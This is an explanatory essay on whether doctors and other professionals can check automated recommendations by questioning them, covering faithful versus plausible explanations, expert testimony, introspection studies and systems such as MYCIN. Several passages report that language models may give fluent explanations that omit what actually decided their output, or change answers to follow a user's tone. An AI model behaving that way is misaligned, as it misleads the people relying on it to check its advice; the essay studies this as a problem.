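# Whether professionals can check automated recommendations by questioning them

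## What it means to check a recommendation by questioning it

Decision-support software takes the facts of a case and returns a recommendation, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a ranking of applicants or a proposed action. A doctor, loan officer or caseworker then decides whether to follow it. One way to check the recommendation is to ask for the reason, object to it and see how the reply holds up, as people do with each other's advice. How well this works depends on what the software can reply and whether the person ends up rejecting more of the bad advice.

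Physicians at a university hospital in Ghent, Belgium, doubted that they could check a software recommendation by questioning it. Van Biesen, Van Cauwenberge and colleagues interviewed thirty of them in July and August 2021 for *An exploration of expectations and perceptions of practicing physicians* (2022). One physician said that a colleague can give arguments and you can react to them, whereas with the software "it ends with a suggestion". Another thought calling a colleague was far easier and more effective.

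Each physician read four written cases, sorted thirty prepared statements about what a decision tool might do in them, and explained the sorting aloud. The tools were hypothetical. The hospital's record system offered no decision support, the physicians had seen little of it, and the cases didn't specify whether the tool followed rules or learned from data. The study also took place more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when chatbots were not yet common at work. The complaint no longer describes what people can do with software, because a user can now type "why?" and get a fluent answer, which may or may not be useful.

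Professionals outside Ghent have expressed the same wish. The 26 practitioners interviewed for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) imagined treating machine-learning models like colleagues and asking them "why did you make this decision?" *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 498 physicians in Germany, most of them radiologists, and 75.7% named a lack of transparency as a concern. In 13 separate interviews, physicians wanted to understand the system's reasoning above all when its conclusion differed from their own.

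### Three questions behind one "why?"

Someone who asks a tool "why?" may want to know whether this output is right, whether the reasons shown on the screen are the ones that produced it, or whether the tool is any good for cases like this one. The Ghent physicians wanted answers of all three kinds, and some said that only peer review or a randomised trial could show how well a tool performs.

The answers can differ. For example, a hypothetical hospital tool might warn that a patient's kidneys may fail within two days and cite a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

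| What happened (invented cases) | Output right? | Rationale the real one? | Tool valid here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's age and an antibiotic drove the score. A separate program wrote the sentence about creatinine. The kidneys are failing, and the hospital has tested the tool on patients like this. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Creatinine did drive the score, but the laboratory swapped two blood samples. The kidneys are fine. The hospital has tested the tool on patients like this. | No | Yes | Yes |
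| Creatinine drove the score and the kidneys are failing. The patient is six years old, and the tool does not predict reliably in children. | Yes | Yes | No |

With the swapped samples, a physician who questions the tool gets a true account of its reasons, but this doesn't help her because she needs a second blood test. With the child, she needs to know which patients the developers tested the tool on, and the rationale for a single warning does not include that information. In the antibiotic case, she does the right thing, but she may also learn to take the warning seriously only when creatinine is up, which is not how the tool works.

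### Faithful, plausible, valid

A rationale is *faithful* if it names the factors that actually determined the output, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept conflating the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model made the prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge then acts on reasons that had no part in the prediction.

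A faithful explanation is also different from a sound justification of the answer. In a definition quoted by *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), the researcher Camburu warns against confusing the two. A rationale can be medically sound without describing how the software reached its answer. It can also be faithful but medically absurd, which is very useful because the physician then knows to ignore the output.

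Readers are poor judges of an explanation's faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The Ghent interviews offer limited support for this. For most of the physicians, having an explanation was enough, whether or not it was correct, because it gave them a sense of control. One felt more confident after seeing that the system followed the same reasoning they did. That comparison tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, and a tool can pass it by accident or by design.

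An unfaithful rationale can still help users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its "reasons". When its answer is correct, it highlights random content words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would find the punctuation odd, distrust those answers and do better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. Experiments therefore need to measure helpfulness and faithfulness separately. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach, because any explanation simplifies, and they would rather ask how faithful a rationale is for a given task or type of case. The yes and no entries in the table above simplify these differences of degree.

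A tool is *valid* if it measures or predicts what its users think it does, in the setting where they use it and for the people they use it on. The evidence for validity is a record comparing many of the tool's outputs with what later happened. A single conversation can't provide that record, though it may reveal, for example, that the record covers only adults.

Users need explanations when a system is *opaque*, meaning that they cannot follow how it gets from input to output. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an output that comes from a separate process from the one that produced the output, like the sentence about creatinine in the antibiotic case. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the extreme version, a text generator that learns to sound like explanations people have written, with no guarantee of faithfulness. They are nearly as wary of the claim that some models are inherently interpretable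 and need no post-hoc explanation. Researchers made this claim about attention, a part of many language systems that gives some words more weight than others, until later work cast doubt on it.

### What stands behind the answer

What a user can learn by questioning a tool depends first on how the tool produces its output. *Requirements analysis for an AI-based clinical decision support system for general practitioners* (Schütze, Holtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned German diagnosis tool that uses several methods side by side, two of which are a convenient starting point.

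The oldest method is written rules. For example, someone writes a rule, often based on a clinical guideline or a regulation, that a warning appears if a doctor orders one drug for a patient who takes another. When a user asks why the warning appeared, the system can show the rule and the facts that triggered it. This answer is faithful as long as the program displays the rule it actually ran, but it does not explain why the rule is a good one. For that, the user has to consult the guideline or whoever wrote the rule. The five general practitioners in the German project wanted to see the source behind each diagnosis so that they could judge its reliability for themselves.

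A fitted statistical model uses a formula that a computer has adjusted to match a large set of past cases, rather than rules that people wrote. The formula gives a new case a probability or a score, which is based on the data and the fitted numbers. (A related method, case-based reasoning, looks up similar past patients and shows them to the user.) If the formula is short, the user can see how much each fact contributed. If it has thousands of terms or more, the model is opaque, and the reasons on the screen usually come from a post-hoc explanation method. In both cases, the explanation describes what was associated with the outcome in past records, which may or may not be what causes it.

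A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. When a user asks why it recommended a drug, it generates more text based on the conversation so far, including its own recommendation. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the new text describes the computation that produced the recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a fluent, coherent and persuasive explanation may still miss the intermediate steps that shaped the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the models' tendency to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones to the way developers train them. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers have to use indirect tests to infer whether an explanation is faithful to it.

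Commercial products may mix these methods. A bank might put a chat window in front of a statistical credit model, an arrangement called a conversational explanation interface. The credit model then produces the score, and a language model writes the replies. A loan officer who uses it needs to know whether a reply reports figures from the credit model or gives a plausible reason that the language model made up.

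### When questioning is a check and when it is reassurance

People question a recommendation in order to act differently on it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, define effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using a system, and the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) looks for a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By this standard, questioning has to lower the user's acceptance of wrong recommendations more than her acceptance of right ones, and both can be counted. If her acceptance of both falls equally, she has only become more suspicious, and if it rises for both, the exchange has reassured her.

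In a hypothetical example of the standard, a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. One user has a long exchange with the tool about every case, and another has a short one.

| Invented figures | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Errors caught | Good advice lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Long exchange | 76 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
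| Short exchange | 79 | 19 | 1 | 1 |

A user who accepts everything accepts 100% of both wrong and right recommendations. The long exchange cuts these rates to 75% for wrong recommendations and 95% for right ones, and the short exchange cuts them to 95% and about 99%. Both exchanges meet the standard, the long one by a wider margin. Neither user is especially sceptical. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy as one sign of excessive reliance. Out of 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, the user accepts 91 after the long exchange and 98 after the short one.

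Which exchange is better depends on what the mistakes cost. The long one catches four more errors and loses three more pieces of good advice. Suppose the tool recommends stopping families' benefits, and count a wrongful stop as ten units of harm and a missed overpayment as one. The long exchange then costs 15 × 10 + 4 = 154 units and the short one 19 × 10 + 1 = 191. Now suppose the tool recommends urgent antibiotics, and that turning down a right recommendation does twice the harm of giving a needless course. The long exchange costs 15 + 4 × 2 = 23 and the short one 19 + 1 × 2 = 21, so the order flips. But accepting everything costs only 20. With these particular numbers, whenever good advice is precious enough for the short exchange to beat the long one, the user would do better still by not asking at all. (All this assumes that a user who rejects a wrong recommendation then does the right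 thing, and that her time is free.)

The comparison with accepting everything is also a bit generous to questioning, because professionals reject some advice without asking anything. Suppose the same figures describe a caseworker's decisions before and after she questions the tool. On her own judgement, she would have accepted 76 right and 15 wrong recommendations. After asking the tool for its reasons and finding them sensible, she accepts 79 right and 19 wrong ones. Her acceptance rate has risen by about 4 percentage points for right advice and 20 percentage points for wrong advice. An auditor who saw a question and an answer logged for every case might well call her work diligent.

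To tell these situations apart, somebody has to record what the user thought before the exchange. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them had participants commit to a judgement before seeing the advice. The informative cases are those where the first judgement and the advice differ, because accepting advice one already agreed with shows very little. The check must also be one that the tool could fail. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue this about methods that translate a language model's internal states into English. They say a proper test must be independent of the explanation and would refute it if it were wrong. A user who would have accepted any fluent reply has not tested the recommendation in this way.

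A rise in correct decisions does not show that people are better at checking recommendations either. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, point out that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong will still score better if they follow more of it, provided the advice is good enough. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to distinguish sensitivity, the ability to tell the cases apart, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before deciding. An explanation may shift the criterion without changing sensitivity.

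In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants could not ask questions, but some saw written explanations and separate verdicts based on the photos and on the specifications. From the barest display to the fullest, acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and acceptance of wrong advice rose from 56.2% to 64.6%, though the differences for wrong advice across the four displays could have been due to chance. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong, accuracy would have fallen only if acceptance of wrong advice had risen by more than three percentage points for each point of right advice, and it rose by a little under one. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had skipped the explanations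 and accepted every recommendation.

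## What questioning a human expert can and cannot establish

Questioning a colleague is often a good way to check her recommendation, but her account of her own reasoning is much less reliable than it sounds. The physicians in Ghent assumed that such questioning works when they compared software with a colleague and judged the software worse.

### One consultation

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old patient who arrives at a hospital short of breath. A scan shows a small clot in one of the lung's smaller arteries. Blood thinners would stop the clot from growing, but the patient has bled from the gut before and has chronic kidney disease. Small clots don't always need treatment, and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician. Dr. Parker, an experienced physician, prefers to watch the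 patient closely without giving blood thinners.

In an invented addition to the case, Parker now phones a haematologist, a specialist in blood disorders. The haematologist recommends a full dose of blood thinners. When she asks why, he says that such clots often come from a larger one in the leg, and asks whether anyone has scanned the legs. Nobody has. He says he would worry much less if the leg veins were clear. Parker mentions that the patient's last bleed was two months ago. The haematologist hadn't known that, and he admits that he has treated few patients with so recent a bleed. He now advises scanning the legs first and not treating if they are clear. He enters this advice in the patient's record under his own name.

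The leg scan is probably the most useful thing Parker gets from the call. It is new evidence about the patient, and its result doesn't depend on how well either doctor argues. The haematologist has also committed himself to a test of his advice. If the scan is clear, he can't keep recommending the full dose unless he finds another reason. His admission of doubt shows Parker where his experience runs out. He revised his view in response to an objection and could say which fact changed it. If he had given way because Parker sounded annoyed, she would have learned nothing about the patient. He will also have to answer for the advice if it goes wrong, which gives him a reason to think before he speaks.

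### Walton's questions

Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, treats advice like this as an argument with a standard form. Someone is an expert in a field, the claim belongs to that field, and the expert asserts it, so it is plausibly true. The argument is defeasible, meaning that it holds only until something turns up against it. Walton gives six critical questions to ask:

- **Expertise:** how credible is this person as an expert?
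- **Field:** does the claim belong to the field in which they are an expert?
- **Opinion:** what did they actually assert that implies the claim?
- **Trustworthiness:** are they personally reliable?
- **Consistency:** do other experts say the same?
- **Backup evidence:** does the assertion rest on evidence?

Under expertise, Walton also asks whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious. A question puts the conclusion on hold until the expert answers it adequately. The argument then stands again, somewhat stronger, until the next question. Walton found that some questions have this effect as soon as someone asks them, while others need supporting evidence. Parker doesn't need a reason to ask the haematologist what his advice is based on, but she should have some grounds for suggesting that a drug company is paying him.

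An expert's failure to answer a question can weaken the reason for accepting his advice without showing that the advice is wrong. Walton borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an object looks red to an observer, giving her a reason to think it is red. When she learns that a red lamp is shining on it, she loses that reason, but she hasn't learned that the object is some other colour. Similarly, a haematologist who can't explain his advice may still be right.

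Mizrahi raises a more basic doubt about whether expert opinion deserves this much attention. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, and that they are open to much the same biases. Walton had replied to an earlier version of the argument that it concerns the bare inference "an expert says so, therefore it is so", which leaves out the questioning. The phone call supports Walton's reply, since by the end Parker is relying more on a leg scan than on anyone's word.

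### Goldman's novice

Parker knows enough medicine to judge the haematologist's argument for herself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers the harder case of a novice who must choose between two disagreeing experts. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

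A novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion, so the expert's arguments are of limited help to her. She can still notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman allows this inference but calls its proper use very delicate. Quick, smooth replies may be a sign of mastery, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give them, and language models do so on almost any subject.

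On agreement, Goldman uses probability to show that a second expert may add nothing. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. Their joint testimony multiplies the odds on H by

P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H) × P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)

The left-hand fraction measures the weight of X's opinion alone, and the right-hand fraction measures how much Y's opinion adds. If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the right-hand fraction equals 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing.

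In an invented example, expert X recommends treatment in 80% of the cases that need it and 20% of those that don't. X's recommendation multiplies the odds that treatment is needed by four, which raises a 50% probability to 80%. If an equally accurate expert, Y, judges the case independently and agrees, the odds multiply by four again and the probability rises to 94%. If Y reads X's note first, and agrees 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, Y's agreement raises the probability only to 86%. If Y always agrees with X, it stays at 80%.

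In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic holds when the two probabilities for Y are equal. It is less clear that they are equal for actual people, since someone who follows a leader may have chosen that leader for good reasons.

An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But he thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. For example, only a specialist can predict today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check the prediction.

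### Which of these carry over to a machine

Several of Walton's questions overlap with Goldman's sources, so the table combines them.

| What to ask | The haematologist (invented) | A machine |
|---|---|---|
| Is the source credible? | A specialist whose past advice Parker remembers as good | Somebody can compare thousands of past outputs with what happened |
| Is this its field? | Clots, yes; bleeding from the gut, less so | Depends on the patients in its tests |
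| What exactly is the claim? | "Treat" turned out to mean "treat unless the legs are clear" | A bare score leaves such conditions out |
| Is it biased or careless? | No stake in the drug, but at the end of a night shift | No fatigue, but its maker has a product to sell |
| Do others agree? | A second haematologist, if he hasn't heard the first one's view | A second tool that learned from the same records may add little |
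| What is the evidence? | The lung scan, and soon the leg scan | Depends on how the tool produces its output |
| How does it meet objections? | One new fact changed his advice, and he said which | A change of answer may only follow the user's tone |

Track records carry over best to automated tools. Parker can have far better track-record data for a widely used tool than for one colleague, though she can't get it by questioning the tool. New evidence carries over in part. Many tools use only the data someone enters and would not have prompted a question about the legs, but some language-model systems now interview patients and propose tests.

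Accountability for advice carries over least well from human experts to automated tools. A tool has no reputation or licence to lose, so a person or a company has to answer for its advice, and opinions differ on who that should be. In the survey by Heinrichs and colleagues, where German physicians could name more than one party, 62.7% held physicians responsible for a wrong diagnosis involving AI, 57.2% the manufacturer and 36.7% the hospital.

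### People misreport their reasons

The comparison so far has assumed that the haematologist's stated reasons are his real ones. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives grounds for doubting this. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it. When 378 people judged four different nightgowns, the right-most again did best.

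In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had said Tide, students said that it was well known or that their mother used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could remember the pairs.

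Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general ideas about what would be a plausible cause. In a study that fits this conclusion well, deleting a description of a baby's messy crib from a passage of a novel made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted an effect very close to the one readers reported, so the readers' reports contained little that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

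Nisbett and Wilson named several limits of these studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some participants may have been right that another factor mattered more than the one under study, and some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The results also do not show that people can never report accurately. Nisbett and Wilson held that people do so when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is about. A shopper may well know what she thought about the stockings without knowing that their position swayed her, but someone checking advice needs to find that unnoticed influence.

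Johansson, Hall and colleagues went further in a 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had. The experiment shows that a person can give a fluent reason with no matching decision behind it. However, a snap judgement about faces is quite different from a medical decision, and a haematologist would presumably notice if someone swapped his recommendation for its opposite. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues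 (2006) noted that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet that no empirical research programme was continuing it.

Much of what Parker gained is useful even if the haematologist's account doesn't give his real reasons. The leg scan is worth doing whether or not worry about the legs led to his advice. Even if he was cautious because a patient had a fatal clot last week, Parker can still judge his argument on its merits. But she can't rely on his account to reveal that patient's influence or to predict how he will judge the next case.

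### Should machines meet a stricter standard?

If people are this unreliable about their own reasons, it may seem unfair to demand better of software. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues made this case in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human decisions are opaque too, and people's own accounts of them are unreliable.
2. Society nevertheless accepts a human decision if the person can justify it with ordinary reasons, such as what she believed and what she was trying to achieve.
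3. A stricter standard for machines would need some relevant difference between machines and people.
4. Opacity is no such difference, since both are opaque.
5. Machines should therefore give reasons of the ordinary sort, and regulators shouldn't demand an account of their inner workings.

Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is justified. They described two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

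The studies above support the claim that human reasoning is opaque too. One physician whom Heinrichs and colleagues interviewed made a similar point: "If you ask five physicians, you get five answers". But shared opacity is weak grounds for holding machines and people to the same standard, because they differ in other ways that matter. When a colleague says that a patient "looked unwell", a listener with similar eyes and training can fill in much of what she left out, and has a fair idea of how such impressions go wrong. Nobody has that background knowledge about a new model. A model's mistake can also recur in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's blind spot mostly affects her own patients. And a machine can often meet a stricter standard with little effort, because a tester can change one fact in the case and run it again, which is impossible with a doctor who remembers the first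 version.

The argument for equal treatment shows that it makes no sense to reject a tool for lacking something that no doctor can provide either, but it doesn't make the tool's stated reasons any more trustworthy. If anything, the evidence on people is a warning against relying on stated reasons from any source.

In the 2025 paper *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, Zohny suggested that some medical systems already show more of their reasoning than doctors do. His example was AMIE, a Google system built on language models, which interviews patients and writes care plans. It sets out the concerns and options step by step and cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations. In a blinded study with simulated patients over three visits, reviewers found that 89% to 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations agreed with guidelines, compared with 75% to 81% for primary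 care physicians. They preferred AMIE's plan in 42% of cases and the physician's in 8%, with no preference in the rest.

These results measure the quality of the plans and don't show that the written steps reflect how the model reached them. Zohny concedes this, citing research by the AI company Anthropic that suggests such models may rely on cues that the steps leave out. He also reports that models that write out their steps make up less in this setting, 0.7% compared with more than 5% for models that don't. That is a good reason to have models write out their steps, but the steps could improve the answer and still omit part of what decided it.

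The citations are easier to check. When AMIE advised on a suspected phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour of the adrenal gland, it cited a specific British guideline, which a doctor can open to check whether AMIE described it accurately. This answers Walton's question about backup evidence, often more fully than a busy colleague would. The doctor still has to decide whether the guideline fits her patient. So AMIE gives more written explanation than most doctors do, and part of it can be checked, but nobody has shown that it reveals more about how AMIE actually decided.

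### When the tool disagrees

Pozzi and colleagues imagine Dr. Parker using PE-TER, a tool that performs about as well as clinicians and has been in routine use for over five years. It recommends the full dose of blood thinners, but she still prefers to watch and wait. They examine three positions on what she should do.

One option is to defer to the tool. Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue that a practitioner who takes her duties as a knower seriously will align her verdict with that of a superior system, though they worry about what this does to patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens (2020) think that deferring can be reasonable even when doctor and algorithm are equally confident, because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts. Pozzi and colleagues object that claims of machine superiority are often inflated, but this objection will weaken wherever tools improve and somebody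 tests them properly. Their stronger objection is that Parker and PE-TER work from different evidence. Parker has seen that the patient is stable and heard how much the patient fears another bleed, and PE-TER may have neither fact.

Others hold that the human should overrule the tool when necessary, and many guidelines require that she be able to. Pozzi and colleagues point out that these guidelines rarely specify when overruling is necessary, so a doctor who dislikes algorithms could reject good advice and still be following them. They give an example of a harmful override on a roller coaster, but they found little research on patients harmed this way.

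Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose that when an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the physician in charge, she must get another physician's opinion. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which Kempt and Nagel think a doctor and a machine cannot do as equals. Pozzi and colleagues reply that there may be no time for this when a patient has a clot in the lung, and that the second doctor may make a third recommendation. The rule also doesn't catch errors that the doctor and the tool share, because it applies only when they disagree. Suppose, using invented figures, that each is wrong in 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 32 cases and are both wrong in 4. If the tool has learned from doctors' records and tends to make the same mistakes, they might both be wrong in 12 cases and disagree in only 16. The rule would then require half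 as many second opinions and miss three times as many shared errors.

Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure and propose that Parker work out why her judgment differs from PE-TER's recommendation. The two may be based on different evidence, or on different weightings of the same evidence or risks. She might then order another test or settle on a short course of blood thinners. This is sensible advice, but it gives a tired doctor little guidance at night, and an auditor would struggle to tell whether she had followed it. A compromise is also not necessarily safer, because a short course could cause a bleed in a patient who needed no drug.

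Parker could first check what data PE-TER had. If nobody entered the recent bleed, she can enter it and run the case again. If the recommendation doesn't change, the leg scan may still settle the matter. If she phones the haematologist, she should describe the patient and ask for his view before she mentions hers or PE-TER's.

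## Questioning rule-based and statistical tools

MYCIN, a medical program developed by a group at Stanford University in the 1970s, already made it easy for users to find out which facts it had, as Dr. Parker could do with PE-TER. It helped physicians identify the bacteria behind a severe infection and choose antibiotics, using several hundred rules that its developers had written with specialists' help. Hospitals never used it routinely, but few later tools have let a user trace a recommendation as far back.

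### What MYCIN could read back

In one MYCIN rule, being round and Gram-negative (not holding a certain purple laboratory dye) is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on a scale up to 1) that a bacterium is *Neisseria*. MYCIN worked backwards through such rules. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could identify it, and the conditions of those rules became new goals. It reached each goal by trying further rules or asking the physician, and it stored every step in a "history tree".

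Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which the physician types the commands WHY and HOW. It runs roughly as follows:

1. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY.
2. MYCIN displays rule 037. The organism is already known to be Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient caught it outside hospital, the rule gives evidence of 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.
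3. The physician types WHY again. MYCIN displays rule 003, which uses the family to work out which organism it is.
4. She types HOW to ask about the oxygen condition. MYCIN replies that rule 027 gave 0.8 for an organism that can live either way and 0.2 for one that lives without oxygen.
5. She types HOW for the Gram stain. MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question she had answered.

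A physician could question MYCIN by asking WHY, which moved up its reasoning tree towards the goal, or HOW, which moved down towards the evidence. The answers faithfully reported MYCIN's reasoning and led to evidence she could check. If she doubted the Gram stain, for example, she could ring the laboratory. She could also ask why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, because the tree recorded which rules had failed and why.

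Sometimes a program's evidence includes the physician's own opinion. In another example, MYCIN lists its evidence that an organism is *E. coli*. It cites three rules, after which its running certainty stood at 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74, and adds that the physician had suggested *E. coli* herself, with a certainty of 0.3. MYCIN combined supporting evidence by multiplying the doubts that each piece left. If her 0.3 was in the total from the start, the three rules alone would have given 1 − 0.26/0.70, or about 0.63. Part of the program's certainty therefore came from her own guess, which she could discover by asking one question.

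### Why the rule is right

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program did not contain this information. A physician could therefore find out that MYCIN had applied the rule, but not the reason for it.

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reports that when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, he found that the people who wrote them had not recorded their reasons. Those reasons matter for checking advice as well as for teaching. For example, one rule withholds a drug from children because it can damage their teeth. Without knowing that reason, a doctor has no basis for deciding that a child with a deadly infection and no other treatment should have the drug anyway.

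Other parts of the program were just as hard to question. If a physician wondered why MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, the reason might be that someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. Clancey explains that the certainty numbers in rules about causes generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. A physician who read 0.8 as an 80% chance would have misunderstood it, and typing HOW would only have shown her more numbers of the same kind.

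The software was only partly to blame. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't. Some justifications were also wrong. For example, medical students learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited this explanation, though the rule still worked.

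Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, tried to put the missing reasons into the software. His test case was a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to its poisonous one. When a user asked the older version why it needed the patient's blood calcium level, it listed its goals, which were to start therapy, check for sensitivities and, at that step, check for sensitivity due to calcium. Swartout compared the program to a cook who can bake a good cake by following a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

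His solution was to have a computer write the advice program and record its reasons. The computer started with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller steps, using two stores of knowledge. One held medical facts, for example that low potassium and digitalis each make parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its rhythm. The other held general methods, such as giving less of a drug if the patient has a condition that makes it more dangerous. The computer searched the facts for findings that fit this method, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a step for each. When a user asked why the new program asked for the potassium level, it could explain that low potassium and digitalis together might cause ventricular fibrillation, a deadly heart rhythm, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low.

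This is a much better answer, and a physician can check it against a textbook. But if someone entered a wrong fact, the answer could be wrong and still well argued. The causal facts also included no numbers, so the developer had to supply any the program needed. XPLAIN could justify a lower dose, but probably not the size of the reduction.

Another problem came up in 1979, when medical students and fellows informally tried the older program. The program prompted users to enter whether the patient's kidney function was stable, and one of them wondered whether "stable" included stable but abnormal. Swartout did not solve this kind of confusion. If that user had guessed wrong, an explanation like MYCIN's would have repeated the mistake as something "you said".

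In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues saw the justification for a rule as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. By the time of *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he saw it as a record of why someone had written the rule, useful for interpreting and improving it later. He recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and now thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. The evidence that MYCIN gave good advice came from a separate 1979 evaluation, in which specialists compared its prescriptions for ten patients with those of physicians and found them at least as acceptable.

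### Objecting to a premise

MYCIN's users could inspect a rule but could not challenge it. Argument-based systems let users challenge a recommendation by storing it as an argument whose premises they can attack. Many of these systems build on Walton's argument forms and critical questions. In a form for medical treatment, the premises are the facts about the patient, a goal, and the claim that the treatment promotes the goal, and the conclusion is that the treatment deserves consideration.

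Castagna, Garton and colleagues (2023), in *EQRbot*, used a related form in a chatbot that advises patients with chronic conditions. Its recommendations rest on an expert opinion, which may be a clinical guideline, and come with ten critical questions, including whether the expert is trustworthy and whether the opinion takes account of the patient's current state. The system treats each question as a possible attack on the recommendation. An argument is acceptable only if other accepted arguments defeat everything that attacks it.

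Suppose a system recommends ibuprofen for back pain. A nurse objects that the patient has kidney disease, which defeats the recommendation. A doctor then finds that the kidney result belonged to another patient. This defeats the nurse's objection, and the recommendation is acceptable again. Anyone reading the record can see which fact changed the outcome, much as Parker could when she told the haematologist about the recent bleed.

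Objections often vary in strength, so some systems use numbers. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had a language model write arguments for and against a claim and give each a score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then computed the verdict. Let b be an argument's starting score, s the combined strength of its supporters and a the combined strength of its attackers. Its final strength is:

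- b + (1 − b)(s − a), if support is at least as strong as attack
- b − b(a − s), if attack is stronger

Supporters with strengths v₁, v₂ and so on have a combined strength of 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, and the strengths of attackers combine in the same way.

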